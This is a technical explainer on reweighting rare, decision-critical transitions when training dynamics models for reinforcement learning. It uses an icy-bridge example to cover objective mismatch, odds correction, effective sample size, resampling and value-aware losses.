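# Reweighting rare or decision-critical transitions when training dynamics models

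## Why an accurate dynamics model can still lead to bad decisions

A dynamics model, also known as a world model, is a learned model that takes a system's current state and an action and predicts the next state, or a probability for each possible next state. Robots and game-playing programs plan with such models by comparing the predicted results of several actions and carrying out the one that looks best.

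Developers usually train dynamics models to be accurate on average over recorded data, but good decisions can depend on events that are very rare in that data. A crash may occur once in thousands of steps, so a model can be badly wrong about crashes with little effect on its average accuracy. Reweighting gives these events more influence on training, either by multiplying their errors by a larger number or by sampling them more often.

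### Training a model and planning with it

The training data consists of transitions, each recording a state, an action and the state that followed. An agent keeps its transitions in a replay buffer, from which training later draws examples. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes the basic loop. The agent acts and adds the new transitions to the buffer, the model trains on the buffer, the model helps improve the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions), and the agent acts again.

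Most dynamics models learn by likelihood training, which adjusts the model's parameters θ to maximize

Σ log p_θ(next state | state, action)

over all recorded transitions. The recorded next states become as probable as possible under the model, and every transition counts equally. With natural logarithms the unit of this score is the nat. Models that output a single predicted state instead of probabilities usually minimize squared error, the squared distance between the predicted next state and the recorded one. That amounts to likelihood training with a bell curve of fixed width around the prediction.

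An agent plans by using the model to predict the state after one action, then feeding that prediction back into the model to predict the state after the next action. A chain of these predictions is called a rollout. The planner runs rollouts for many candidate action sequences and picks the one with the highest total predicted reward, where the reward is a number that scores each step. Long rollouts take a lot of computation and accumulate errors, so many planners stop after a few steps and score the last predicted state with a value function, which estimates the total future reward from a state.

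### The icy bridge

Suppose a truck has to cross a river. It can take the direct route over an icy bridge, where 1 in 1,000 crossings ends in a crash, or a safe detour. A crash costs 10,000, and the detour costs 5. The expected crash cost of the bridge is 0.001 × 10,000 = 10, so the truck should take the detour. The bridge would be the better choice only if the crash probability were below 5 / 10,000, or 1 in 2,000.

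Suppose a model estimates the probability of a crash as 1 in 10,000. It then predicts an expected crossing cost of 0.0001 × 10,000 = 1, less than the detour's cost of 5, so the planner sends the truck over the ice. But the true average cost of a crossing is 10.

The likelihood that this model loses per crossing, compared with a model that has the true probabilities, is

0.001 × ln(0.001 / 0.0001) + 0.999 × ln(0.999 / 0.9999) ≈ 0.0023 − 0.0009 = 0.0014 nats.

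The first term is the penalty for giving crashes a tenth of their true probability, weighted by the low frequency of crashes. The second is a small gain, because the model gives slightly too much probability to safe crossings, which make up nearly all of the data.

A loss of 0.0014 nats is very small. If the model also predicts the truck's position with a bell curve, misplacing the center of that curve by a twentieth of its standard deviation adds about as much loss. The 0.0014 also applies only to bridge crossings, so if one transition in a hundred is a crossing, the average loss over the buffer changes by 0.000014 nats. The mistake is even harder to see in squared error. If a crash is coded as 1 and a safe crossing as 0, the mistake adds 0.0009², less than a millionth, to an unavoidable squared error of about 0.001.

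A third model, one that exaggerates the danger, makes the problem plainer.

| Crash probability in the model | Likelihood lost per crossing (nats) | Predicted cost of crossing | Planner's choice | Real average cost per trip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 (true) | 0 | 10 | Detour | 5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0014 | 1 | Cross | 10 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.0067 | 100 | Detour | 5 |

The exaggerating model loses nearly five times as much likelihood as the complacent one but leads to the right choice. A developer who chose between them by likelihood would pick the wrong model for this trip. But if the detour cost 50, crossing would be right, and using the exaggerating model would still lead to the detour.

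### Objective mismatch

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this problem "objective mismatch" in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. The model is trained for predictive accuracy by maximizing the likelihood of recorded transitions, an objective that doesn't depend on reward, but it is then used to choose actions that maximize expected reward.

Planning tends to make the gap worse. A planner searches for the action with the best predicted result, so it often selects actions whose results the model overestimates. The bridge scores well because the model underestimates the risk of a crash.

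Lambert and colleagues looked for the mismatch on two standard simulated tasks, cartpole (a cart balances a pole) and half-cheetah (a two-legged figure runs). They collected 1,000 cartpole models and 2,400 half-cheetah models and plotted each model's likelihood against the reward a planner earned with it. They measured likelihood on three kinds of data. On expert data, recorded from high-reward runs, higher likelihood tended to go with higher reward. The trend weakened as the data covered more of the state space, and on data representing the whole space there was no clear trend. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the lowest half-cheetah correlation as 0.07.

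The mismatch also appeared within a single training run. On cartpole, the models that output probabilities reached their best reward at a very different point in training from their best score on held-out validation data. Reward fell while the validation score was still slowly improving. Models trained on squared error never reached full performance, even on this easy task.

Lambert and colleagues attacked a cartpole model by searching for small changes to its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell from 176 to 98, while the likelihood rose slightly. Along an expert run, the plans from the two models were similar except at one moment, when a small change in the predictions greatly changed the chosen action. Ordinary training does not search for bad models, so the attack doesn't measure how often they arise. It does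 show that they exist very close to good ones, and that likelihood cannot be used to tell the two apart.

There is still a theoretical case for training on accuracy, and Wei and colleagues trace it to a result called the simulation lemma. In the version they give, for a policy that behaves like the one that collected the data, the gap between the total reward predicted by the model and the total reward in the real world is at most

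√2 · γ · R_max / (1 − γ)² × √ε.

Here ε is an upper bound on the model's average likelihood loss per transition, R_max is the size of the largest reward, and γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that scales down rewards with each further step. The first term vanishes when ε is zero. A second term grows as the policy departs from the one that collected the data.

For rare disasters, however, the guarantee is almost useless. If the largest reward is a crash penalty of 10,000 and γ = 0.9, a loss of 0.0014 nats allows a gap of about 48,000. To guarantee a gap below 5, the penalty for taking the detour, the loss would have to fall to about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ nats. The bound covers the worst case, and the model's actual error about a crossing is only 9, but that is enough to reverse the decision.

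### The first remedy: weights around a good trajectory

Lambert and colleagues also proposed a reweighting scheme as a fix. They reasoned that a model's limited capacity should go to the states that matter for the task. They took an expert trajectory of 200 cartpole steps, measured the distance d of every training transition from it, and multiplied that transition's loss by a weight proportional to e^(−d). The weight was therefore largest along the expert trajectory and close to zero far from it.

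In tests on training sets of 10 to 2,500 transitions, the weights improved reward on the smaller sets, but results on the larger ones varied more from run to run. Performance also dropped when the training data lay too close to the expert trajectory, because the planner sometimes left that trajectory and the model had too little training data from the states around it.

Lambert and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme needs a good trajectory in advance, when finding one is usually the reason for training the model. They considered weighting by reward instead, which needs no expert, but expected this to focus the model on the area near the goal and neglect the steps that lead there.

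Rare hazards pose a further problem for distance weighting. An expert who knows about the ice takes the detour, so the bridge lies off the expert trajectory. Distance weighting would then shrink the weight of the transitions that show why crossing the bridge is a bad idea. A model can need accurate predictions for places that a good policy never visits, because those predictions keep the policy away from them.

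Wei and colleagues screened 85 search results on objective mismatch and kept 46 papers that proposed a remedy, which they sort into four families. Distribution correction adjusts for training data that came from the wrong policy or the wrong model. Value equivalence, the most common family, includes value-aware losses and requires only that the model produce the right value estimates. Control-as-inference derives both model and policy training from one probabilistic objective. Differentiable planning builds the planner into training so that the model and policy can be trained on the same objective.

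### Tests on newer and larger models

The cleanest recent evidence comes from *Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026), which uses an 8-by-8 grid where an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe the state, of which six matter for the task and six are distractions, such as a colored light. Adding noise to either group let Wang and colleagues change where a model's errors fell while holding its total error fixed. A model with its errors on the distractions reached the goal in 97% of episodes, while one with its errors mostly on the relevant numbers reached it in 37%, though their total errors differed by only 1%. Across 55 models, total error had a rank correlation of only −0.25 with success, compared with −0.84 for error on the six relevant numbers. However, most of the 55 were artificially noisy copies of the true dynamics, and neither measure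 gave a reliable ranking of the seven learned models.

Wang and colleagues trained one model on 12,000 transitions from random behavior, in which the agent rarely picked up the key. The model's average errors were small everywhere, but at the moment of pickup it predicted 0.19 for "carrying the key". The correct value is 1, and opening the door requires at least 0.5. Every rollout through the door therefore appeared to fail, and the agent never reached the goal, although the model's total error matched that of models with 97% success. When Wang and colleagues gave key pickups and door openings more weight in training on a better-balanced data set, success rose from 75% to 79%. The second figure has a margin of error of 7 points, so the gain is only suggestive.

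For models that learn from video frames, improving prediction accuracy seems to improve control at first and then stop helping. Cheung and He (2026), in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, continued training a released latent world model, which predicts a compressed representation of the next frame instead of its pixels. On a block-pushing task, the first extra pass over the data cut one-step error by 32% and raised planning success from 90% to about 94%. Over the next four passes, error kept falling but success stayed flat. Across the fifteen checkpoints from those five passes (three runs each), the correlation between error and success was −0.010. On a navigation task, reducing error by 93% did not improve planning.

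Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, found something similar with the same type of model on that navigation task. Among three checkpoints, the more accurate ones planned better toward near goals, but the least accurate one planned much better than the others toward distant goals. The evidence is thin, with only three checkpoints and one random seed each.

Cheung and He also examined block positions that were rare in the training data. The original model predicted less accurately for these positions, and planning with it succeeded in 80% of episodes, compared with 100% for common positions. After they resampled the data to raise the share of rare positions from 27% to 44%, planning success at those positions rose by 1.2 percentage points, well within the noise. Rare positions are less serious than rare disasters, but the null result suggests that training a model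 on more of the rare cases does not necessarily change the decisions made with it.

Developers often judge large video models by how good the video looks. *WorldArena* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) scored 14 models on 16 measures of video quality. The combined score correlated at 0.825 with human ratings, at 0.600 with the models' usefulness for producing robot training data, and at only 0.360 with success when the models were used to plan a robot's actions. The last figure is rough because it comes from only six models, tested on two tasks.

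A model with a high video score can also be good at control. The robot model in *Motubrain* (2026) leads the WorldArena ranking and succeeds in 95.8% of trials across 50 simulated manipulation tasks. It earned its video score in a separate mode that only predicts, so its success as a controller is weak evidence that one ability causes the other.

Some kinds of predictive accuracy matter more for decisions than others. In *World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), agents used video models to decide where to move in order to identify a partly hidden object. Attractive video did not guarantee success, but success rose with how closely the predicted view matched the real view after a given action. The success rate with one large model, Wan2.1, rose from 58.3% to 62.6% after further training on recorded actions and their results. Accurately predicting the result of each action therefore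 helps control, but an average over everything in the picture is a poor measure of that accuracy.

No one has found an offline score that reliably predicts whether a dynamics model will lead to good decisions. *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) tested several statistics on repeated training runs with the same data and settings, and none predicted which runs would collapse. *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (2026), a survey of benchmarks, finds that most can't show this either. Some score predictions without using them to choose actions, and others test an agent's actions without comparing it to a matched agent that makes no predictions.

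### Where the mismatch comes from

Some planning failures have nothing to do with the model, so no change to its training loss would fix them. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) replaced a learned model with the real simulator, which predicts perfectly, on sixteen simulated robot-arm tasks. With five-step rollouts, success still fell from 92% to 41% when the target moved from five steps away to twenty. The planner scored each rollout by how near it came to the target, which is a bad guide when no rollout can reach it. Using a learned predictor 81 times larger improved predictions but did not allow planning any further ahead. In *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods* (2024), which studies algorithms that use short rollouts to improve a value function, perfect dynamics made learning only marginally more efficient than learned dynamics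 did.

Objective mismatch disappears when the model is exact. The true probabilities maximize expected likelihood, and a planner that uses them computes the true expected costs, 10 for the bridge and 5 for the detour. The two objectives conflict only among imperfect models, where the choice of objective affects which errors remain. Models stay imperfect because data, optimization and capacity are limited, and any of these limits can lead to the bad decision at the bridge.

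If each crossing has a 0.1% chance of a crash, there is a 37% chance (0.999 to the power of 1,000) that 1,000 recorded crossings include no crashes. The best-fitting crash probability is then zero, and loss weights can't correct it because there is no recorded crash to upweight. Reducing the chance of recording no crashes to 5% takes about 3,000 crossings.

Even when the buffer contains crashes, imperfect optimization can leave the model's predicted crash probability wrong. Training uses small batches, and only about 6% of batches of 64 crossings contain a crash. Correcting the predicted probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 lowers the model's average loss on crossings only from 0.0093 to 0.0079 nats. If crossings are a small part of the buffer, a developer who stops training when the loss seems to level off may well stop before that correction is complete.

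Limited capacity is the hardest problem to fix because, as Wei and colleagues note, a model's error in complex environments may stay above zero even with infinite data. Suppose a model cannot distinguish an icy bridge from a dry one and must give both the same crash probability. If one crossing in ten is icy, icy crossings end in a crash 1 time in 1,000, and dry crossings never do, the probability that maximizes likelihood is 0.1 × 0.001, or 1 in 10,000. This estimate leads to the decision to send the truck across, even though it is the best fit available to the model under likelihood training. Giving icy crossings more weight in the loss would move the shared probability toward 1 in 1,000 but worsen the fit on dry days.

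## What a loss weight does to the fitted probabilities

If each recorded transition i has a loss weight w_i, a number that multiplies its error, likelihood training becomes a search for the parameters θ that maximize

Σ w_i · log p_θ(next state_i | state_i, action_i).

Training with every weight equal to 1 is ordinary likelihood training. Only the ratios between weights affect the best fit, because multiplying every weight by the same number does not move the maximum of the weighted likelihood.

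An input-dependent weight depends only on the state and the action, for example a weight of 100 on every icy crossing, however it ends. An outcome-dependent weight also depends on what happened next, for example a weight of 100 on crossings that ended in a crash. Both give crashes more influence on training, and their code can differ by a single line, but only outcome-dependent weights make a perfectly trained model overestimate the probability of a crash.

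### Weighting the situation

Take a single state and action, such as an icy bridge and the decision to cross it. Let P(s′) be the true probability of each next state s′, and q(s′) the model's probability. With plenty of data, this situation contributes to the objective in proportion to

w · Σ P(s′) log q(s′).

A weight w that depends only on the input is the same for every outcome, so it factors out of the sum. For any positive w, the sum is largest when q equals P. A model that can represent the true probabilities in every situation therefore has the same optimum with or without such weights.

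If the model can't represent the truth everywhere, the weights affect which errors remain. Consider again the model that cannot distinguish an icy bridge from a dry one, with one crossing in ten icy. If icy crossings get weight w, the best shared crash probability is

(0.1w × 0.001) / (0.1w + 0.9).

Without weighting, the fitted probability is 1 in 10,000. At w = 9 it reaches 1 in 2,000, where crossing and a detour costing 5 are equally good under the fitted model. With any larger weight, the planner takes the detour.

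Weighting is not automatically an improvement. If one crossing in ten is icy, a truck that can't recognize ice incurs an average penalty of 1 per trip by always crossing and 5 by always taking the detour, so the unweighted model leads to the rule with the lower penalty. A weight of 9 amounts to assuming that half of all future crossings will be icy. That weight is right if the truck is heading into winter, but not if the recorded mix of days will continue.

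### Weighting the outcome

Now suppose that crashes have weight w, safe crossings have weight 1, and the true crash probability is p. The expected objective for a fitted crash probability q is

wp · log q + (1 − p) · log(1 − q).

Setting the derivative to zero gives wp/q = (1 − p)/(1 − q), and therefore

q = wp / (wp + 1 − p).

At p = 0.001 and w = 100, the fitted probability is 0.1/1.099, or about 0.091. The planner then computes an expected cost of 910 per bridge crossing instead of 10, so it would take even a detour costing 50. More data and a larger network won't help, because 0.091 is the probability that minimizes the weighted loss.

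The error compounds in rollouts. The true chance of at least one crash in ten crossings is about 1%, but it is 61% in a rollout that uses the weighted model at every step.

With more than two outcomes, the fitted probability of each next state is proportional to its weight times its true probability. The rule also covers weights that aren't defined in terms of crashes but still depend on the outcome, such as those based on the model's error on a recorded transition and those in focal loss, which shrinks the contribution of examples the model already predicts well. Upweighting the last few seconds before each crash also selects by outcome, because otherwise identical seconds that ended safely keep their old weight.

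Developers sometimes exaggerate the crash probability deliberately. Suppose a warning system only outputs "crash" or "no crash", and its developer sets w to the cost of a missed crash divided by the cost of a false alarm. The fitted probability then exceeds one half exactly when warning has a lower expected cost than not warning. A planner, however, already multiplies the crash probability by the crash cost of 10,000, so including that cost in the training weights would count it twice.

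### Correcting the odds

The bias has a simple form in terms of odds, the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. The formula for q is equivalent to

q / (1 − q) = w × p / (1 − p),

so dividing the predicted odds by w recovers the true odds. In the example, the fitted probability of 0.091 has odds of about 0.1. Dividing by 100 gives 0.001, and the predicted cost of crossing returns to 10.

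Statisticians worked out this correction long before it became useful for neural dynamics models. In *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, King and Zeng (2001) applied it to 303,814 yearly observations of pairs of countries, of which only 1,042 were at war. They recommended collecting all the wars and a small random sample of the peaceful pairs, which could save up to 99% of the variable costs of data collection. Selecting observations by outcome in this way makes the correction necessary, whereas selecting them by explanatory variables does not. Likewise, loss weights need the correction if they depend on the outcome, but not if they depend only on the input.

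Logistic regression models the logarithm of the odds as a constant plus a weighted sum of the inputs. King and Zeng correct the constant by subtracting

ln[ ((1 − τ)/τ) × (ȳ/(1 − ȳ)) ],

where τ is the share of events in the real population and ȳ their share in the sample. For the bridge, τ is 0.001 and the weighted share ȳ is 0.091, so the correction is ln 100, or about 4.6. All the other coefficients stay as they are.

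The correction also works for neural networks. In *Nonuniform Negative Sampling and Log Odds Correction with Rare Events Data*, Wang, Zhang and Wang (2021) keep every rare event and only a fraction π of the other examples. They add −log π to the network's log-odds during training and leave it out when making predictions, so the network's own output estimates the true log-odds. The fraction π can vary from one example to the next, and the method has a lower variance than undoing the sampling with loss weights.

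Image classification uses the same arithmetic in reverse. *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment* (Menon, Jayasumana et al., 2020) starts with a model of the true class frequencies and subtracts the logarithm of each class's frequency from that class's score, so that the model predicts rare classes more often. The aim is a low error rate averaged equally over classes, which suits a photo labeler but not a planner that needs real probabilities. Menon et al. also warn that the probabilities neural networks predict often don't match observed frequencies and may need to be calibrated separately before any such adjustment.

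With unlimited data and capacity, an exact correction returns the model to where unweighted training would have ended. Weighting followed by correction can therefore help only a model that falls short of that ideal, for instance by getting it to learn about crashes before training stops. King and Zeng add that if the model has the wrong form, its other coefficients can also depend on the mix of events in the sample, so shifting the constant doesn't fully undo the selection. In that case they prefer to weight the sampled data back to the real proportions during fitting.

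Unweighted logistic regression is also biased, because it underestimates rare events in small samples. By a rough approximation in King and Zeng, fitting 10,000 crossings with 10 crashes would give log-odds that are about 0.05 too low, a 5% error in the odds. Underestimating crashes is the dangerous direction, but this error is much smaller than the 100-fold overestimate of the odds caused by a crash weight of 100.

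### The same bias in squared error

For a model trained on squared error, the best weighted prediction m for a target y minimizes the average of w(y − m)², which gives

m = E[wy] / E[w] = E[y] + Cov(w, y) / E[w],

where E is the average over possible outcomes for the same state and action. The prediction shifts by the covariance of weight and target, divided by the mean weight. An input-dependent weight is constant across those outcomes, so its covariance with the target is zero and the prediction doesn't move. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CAER*, derive the same expression for a video model that gives more weight to the parts of a scene an action affects.

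If a crash counts as 1 and a safe crossing as 0, the covariance is about 0.0989 and the mean weight is 1.099. The shift is their ratio, 0.090, which raises the prediction from 0.001 to 0.091, as before. Now suppose the model predicts speed, and the truck leaves the bridge at 40 km/h after a safe crossing and at 0 after a crash. The true mean is 39.96 km/h, but a model trained with crashes weighted by 100 predicts about 36.4. The next step of the rollout then starts from a speed at which no truck leaves the bridge.

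Dividing odds can't correct this prediction, because the model outputs a single speed and no crash probability. The developer would need to know the covariance for each state and action, or train a model that outputs probabilities.

### The price in variance

Unequal weights also make estimates noisier, because a few heavily weighted transitions dominate the average. The usual measure of this cost is the effective sample size,

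(Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²,

the number of equally weighted transitions that would give about the same variance. Take 10,000 crossings with 10 crashes, and weight each crash by 100. The weights sum to 9,990 + 1,000 = 10,990, and their squares sum to 9,990 + 100,000 = 109,990. The effective sample size is 10,990² / 109,990, or about 1,100. For anything the model estimates from all the crossings, such as the truck's usual speed, the developer has in effect thrown away about nine tenths of the data.

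| Weight on crashes | Fitted crash probability | Predicted cost of crossing | Effective sample size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.001 | 10 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 0.0099 | 99 | about 9,300 |
| 100 | 0.091 | 910 | about 1,100 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | about 5,000 | about 40 |

The last row is close to full class balancing, in which crashes and safe crossings have equal total weight. Input-dependent weights avoid the bias in the fitted probabilities, but they reduce the effective sample size. If 1,000 of 10,000 transitions are icy crossings with weight 100 and the rest have weight 1, the effective sample size is about 1,200, and the model learns mostly from the icy crossings.

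Weighting doesn't make the estimated crash probability more certain. Wang (2020), in *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events*, proved that the error in estimates of rare-event probabilities shrinks with the square root of the number of events, not the number of records. With 10 crashes, the estimated odds are uncertain by about a third, whatever the weight. Wang also showed that training on extra copies of the events can increase the variance of the estimates, even after correcting for the bias.

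Discarding safe crossings, however, can make an estimate only slightly less precise. For a model that only has to estimate one crash probability, the standard error of the log-odds is about √(1/crashes + 1/safe crossings). With 10 crashes and 9,990 safe crossings, it is 0.32. Keeping only 100 of the safe crossings raises it to 0.33, and keeping only 10 raises it to 0.45. King and Zeng accordingly advise that collecting more than about two to five times as many non-events as events is seldom worthwhile. Discarding safe crossings does more harm to a dynamics model, because it must also predict how trucks move when nothing goes wrong, and the discarded crossings contain that information.

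When the data contain no crashes, there are none for outcome-dependent weights to upweight, and input-dependent weights can make the model underestimate the risk even more. For example, upweighting a thousand icy crossings that all happened to end safely pushes a model with limited capacity further toward predicting that ice is harmless.

### Weighting or resampling

A developer can draw crashes from the buffer 100 times as often instead of multiplying their loss by 100. Both methods move the parameters in the same direction on average, so they have the same optimum and bias, and the odds correction applies to both.

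However, stochastic gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, adjusts the parameters after each small batch of examples, and these adjustments rarely match the average. With loss weighting, most batches contain no crash and lower the crash probability slightly, while an occasional batch contains one and raises it sharply because the crash's loss is multiplied by 100. With resampling, crashes make up 9.1% of draws, so a typical batch of 64 has about six of them and the adjustments are much steadier.

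The difference is easy to calculate for a model with a single adjustable number, the log-odds of a crash. At the optimum, if both methods make the same average adjustment per step, the variance of the adjustments is w/(wp + 1 − p)² times as large with loss weighting as with resampling. For the bridge, it is about 83 times as large. A developer can reduce the noise with smaller steps or larger batches, but both slow training.

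In *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, An, Ying and Zhu (2020) attribute the advantage of resampling to this interaction with the optimizer. They use simple examples to analyze which solutions remain stable under noisy steps, and they report the same advantage in experiments on regression, classification and predicting one policy's value from another's data.

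Resampling can cause overfitting when there are very few rare examples. In 10,000 draws from the bridge data, each of the 10 crashes appears about 91 times, and a large network may memorize the details of those crashes instead of learning what makes a bridge dangerous. Loss weighting doesn't avoid this risk, because it gives the crashes the same total influence.

Dropping common examples avoids repeating rare ones but shrinks the training set. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, analyzed retraining only the last layer of a network. In their theory, cutting the common class to the size of the rare one produced higher error on both classes than a well-chosen loss weight. The gap closed only when examples greatly outnumbered the parameters being trained.

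### Weights that fade during training

The formulas so far describe a model that has reached the optimum of its weighted loss, but large networks can behave differently. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained image classifiers to tell cats from dogs, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the share of test images labeled "dog" increased with the relative weight on dogs. After 1,000 passes over the data, most of the weighted networks labeled about the same share of images "dog" as unweighted ones did.

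They then removed part of one class and tried to compensate by weighting the remaining examples. The removal shifted the networks' predictions toward the larger class, and the weights did not reverse the shift.

A network separates its training data when it puts every example on the correct side of its decision boundary. It can then reduce the loss further by scaling up its parameters, which makes every prediction more confident. For an example classified correctly by a margin m, measured in log-odds, the loss is close to e^(−m). Multiplying that loss by 100 has the same effect as reducing the margin by ln 100, or about 4.6. As the parameters grow, the margins grow without limit, so this fixed reduction matters less and less.

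*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) developed a theory of this. It proved that, for linear models on separable data, training approaches the boundary with the widest margin whatever the weights are, and the weights affect only how fast. The remaining distance shrinks in proportion to 1/log t after t steps, which is so slow that the weights can matter for a long time in practice. When Byrd and Lipton trained the language model BERT to recognize paraphrases, its predictions under the more extreme weights took over 100 passes through the training data to settle, while developers typically stop after three or four.

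Regularization can preserve some of the weights' effect. Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularization, which penalizes large parameters, restored part of it. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not, and Xu and colleagues explain that it doesn't stop the parameters from growing. Stopping training early also preserves some of the effect. But the size of the effect then depends on the penalty or the stopping time as well as on w, so the odds correction becomes unreliable. If the weights have lost their influence and the model predicts the true probability of 1 in 1,000, dividing its odds by 100 gives about 1 in 100,000, and the truck goes back onto the ice.

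*Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) explains why weights help early in training. Zhao and Thrampoulidis trained a small network on handwritten digits, with 100 examples of each of two digits and 10 of each of two others. Without weights, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40 but the rare ones only by step 183. With weights, it made balanced progress on all four by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, the features of a class R times as common as another are learned about √R times as fast. Suitable weights equalize these speeds, but training ends in the same place with or without them.

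Stromberg and colleagues study models that have too few parameters to separate the classes perfectly but still have many relative to the number of examples. In these models, weights have a lasting effect but must be larger than the usual ratio of class frequencies. If 20% of examples belong to the rare class and there is one parameter for every five examples, the weight that equalizes the two error rates is 7 instead of 4. No finite weight can equalize them once the number of parameters per example exceeds twice the rare class's share. For crashes at 1 in 1,000, equalizing the error rates would therefore require at least 500 transitions per parameter, so a model trained on 10,000 transitions could have only about 20 parameters. These figures come from an idealized model with two bell-shaped classes, and equal error rates are a different goal from accurate probabilities. Still, they suggest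 that weights work poorly for very rare events even when a network is far too small to memorize its data.

### Does the effect fade for noisy transitions?

The same icy crossing can end safely or in a crash, whereas a cat photo has one correct label. If the buffer contains two crossings with identical states and actions but different outcomes, no model can separate them. Xu and colleagues proved that on the inseparable part of a data set, the loss weights determine a unique solution for a linear model, and training converges to it. In that case, upweighting crashes biases the model toward predicting them, and further training doesn't remove that bias.

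*Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (Vo, 2025) shows both behaviors on a toy data set of two interlocking crescents of points. Logistic regression can't separate the crescents because it can only draw a straight line, and after 10,000 passes through the data its line still depended on the weights. A small neural network separated them and ended up with nearly the same boundary under every weighting. Vo also tried input-dependent weights on photos of animals and vehicles, but that test is uninformative because all the models scored about 50%, no better than chance.

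Training data can still be separable when outcomes are random. Real states contain continuous measurements, so no two recorded crossings match exactly, and a large enough network can use the differences to memorize which crossings ended in a crash. Byrd and Lipton tested this by flipping the labels of 5% of their training images. The true classes now overlapped, but the network could still fit every label, and the weights again had little effect on its final predictions.

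Loss weights therefore lose their effect if the model memorizes its data. A dynamics model that memorized its data would predict crashes around the 10 recorded ones and safety everywhere else, and no choice of weights would turn those predictions into sensible probabilities. Developers try to prevent memorization by checking predictions on held-out data, penalizing large parameters and stopping training early, and these precautions also keep loss weights effective. A buffer that keeps growing as the agent acts also gives the model less time to memorize any one transition. Most of the bias from outcome-dependent weights should therefore remain in a well-trained dynamics model.

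That is an inference from classifiers, since the experiments on fading used images, text and toy data instead of recorded transitions. A developer can check it by comparing the average predicted crash probability with the crash frequency on similar held-out, unweighted crossings. The ratio of the predicted odds to the observed odds estimates how strongly the weights are acting, and dividing the predicted odds by this ratio is safer than dividing them by the nominal w. With only 10 held-out crashes, however, the ratio is uncertain by about a third.

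## Weighting errors by their effect on estimated value

The loss weights described so far require a developer to decide in advance which transitions matter. A value-aware loss instead uses the agent's value function to weight each prediction error by how much it changes the estimated value, so crashes should automatically get a high weight once the agent has learned how bad they are.

Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski (2017) introduced this loss in *Value-Aware Loss Function for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. They call likelihood training "an overkill" because it ignores the structure of the decision problem.

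### Deriving the loss

A value-based planner scores an action a in state s by adding the expected reward to the discounted expected value of the next state:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

With a learned model, the planner has to use the model's probabilities P̂ in place of P. If the reward is known, the resulting error in the score is γ times

Σ [P̂(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, a)] V(s′).

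The value-aware loss is the square of this sum, averaged over the recorded states and actions.

In the bridge example, suppose a crashed truck has a value of −10,000 and a truck safely across has a value of 0. The true expected value of a crossing is −10. The model that puts crashes at 1 in 10,000 predicts −1, so it is off by 9 and has a value-aware loss of 9² = 81. Its likelihood loss was 0.0014 nats. These two losses have different units, so it is more useful to compare each with the loss from another error. Shifting the truck's predicted position by a twentieth of a standard deviation produces about the same likelihood loss, but almost no value-aware loss if the exact position hardly affects future reward.

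With only two outcomes, the loss simplifies to

(V(safe) − V(crash))² × (q − p)²,

where p is the true crash probability and q the model's. This is the squared error in the crash probability, multiplied by the square of what is at stake. For the bridge the multiplier is 10,000², or 100 million. It is the same however a crossing ends, so it acts as an input-dependent weight: the best fit is still q = p, and the prediction needs no odds correction.

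The weight matters when a model has to trade one error against another. Suppose a model can't distinguish bridges from wide roads and must give both the same probability of a skid. One stretch in ten is a bridge, where trucks skid 1 time in 1,000 and every skid causes a crash. On the roads, they skid 1 time in 10,000 and the skids are harmless. Likelihood training fits the average, 0.00019, which puts the expected cost of crossing the bridge at 1.9, so the truck crosses. The value-aware loss ignores errors where skids are harmless, so the model fits 0.001 and the truck takes the detour.

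This weighting does not help the earlier model, which couldn't distinguish icy bridges from dry ones. A crash costs 10,000 on either, so both kinds of crossing get the same weight and the best shared crash probability is again 1 in 10,000.

A smaller value error also doesn't always lead to a better decision. With the model that predicts a crash in 1 of 100 crossings, the loss is 8,100 but the planner still chooses the detour. With the model whose loss is 81, it chooses the ice. This can happen because the loss depends on the size of the value error, not on whether the error changes which action looks best. Still, the loss gives a usable guarantee. If the planner knows the detour's value, any model with a loss below 25 misjudges the value of crossing by less than 5, so the planner chooses the detour. The corresponding guarantee from likelihood required a loss of about 10⁻¹¹ nats.

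### The worst case over many value functions

An agent doesn't know the value function when it starts training its model. Farahmand and colleagues therefore chose a class F of possible value functions and penalized the model for the worst of them:

average over (s, a) of max over V in F of ( Σ [P(s′ | s, a) − P̂(s′ | s, a)] V(s′) )².

The result depends heavily on the choice of F. If F contains only constant functions, every model has zero loss, however inaccurate it is. If F instead contains every function with values between −10,000 and 10,000, the worst function for the bridge assigns 10,000 to one outcome and −10,000 to the other, so the error is 0.0009 × 20,000 = 18 and the loss is 324. But moving the same 0.0009 of probability between two harmless positions on the far bank would also give a loss of 324, so errors involving crashes no longer get more weight than harmless errors of the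 same size.

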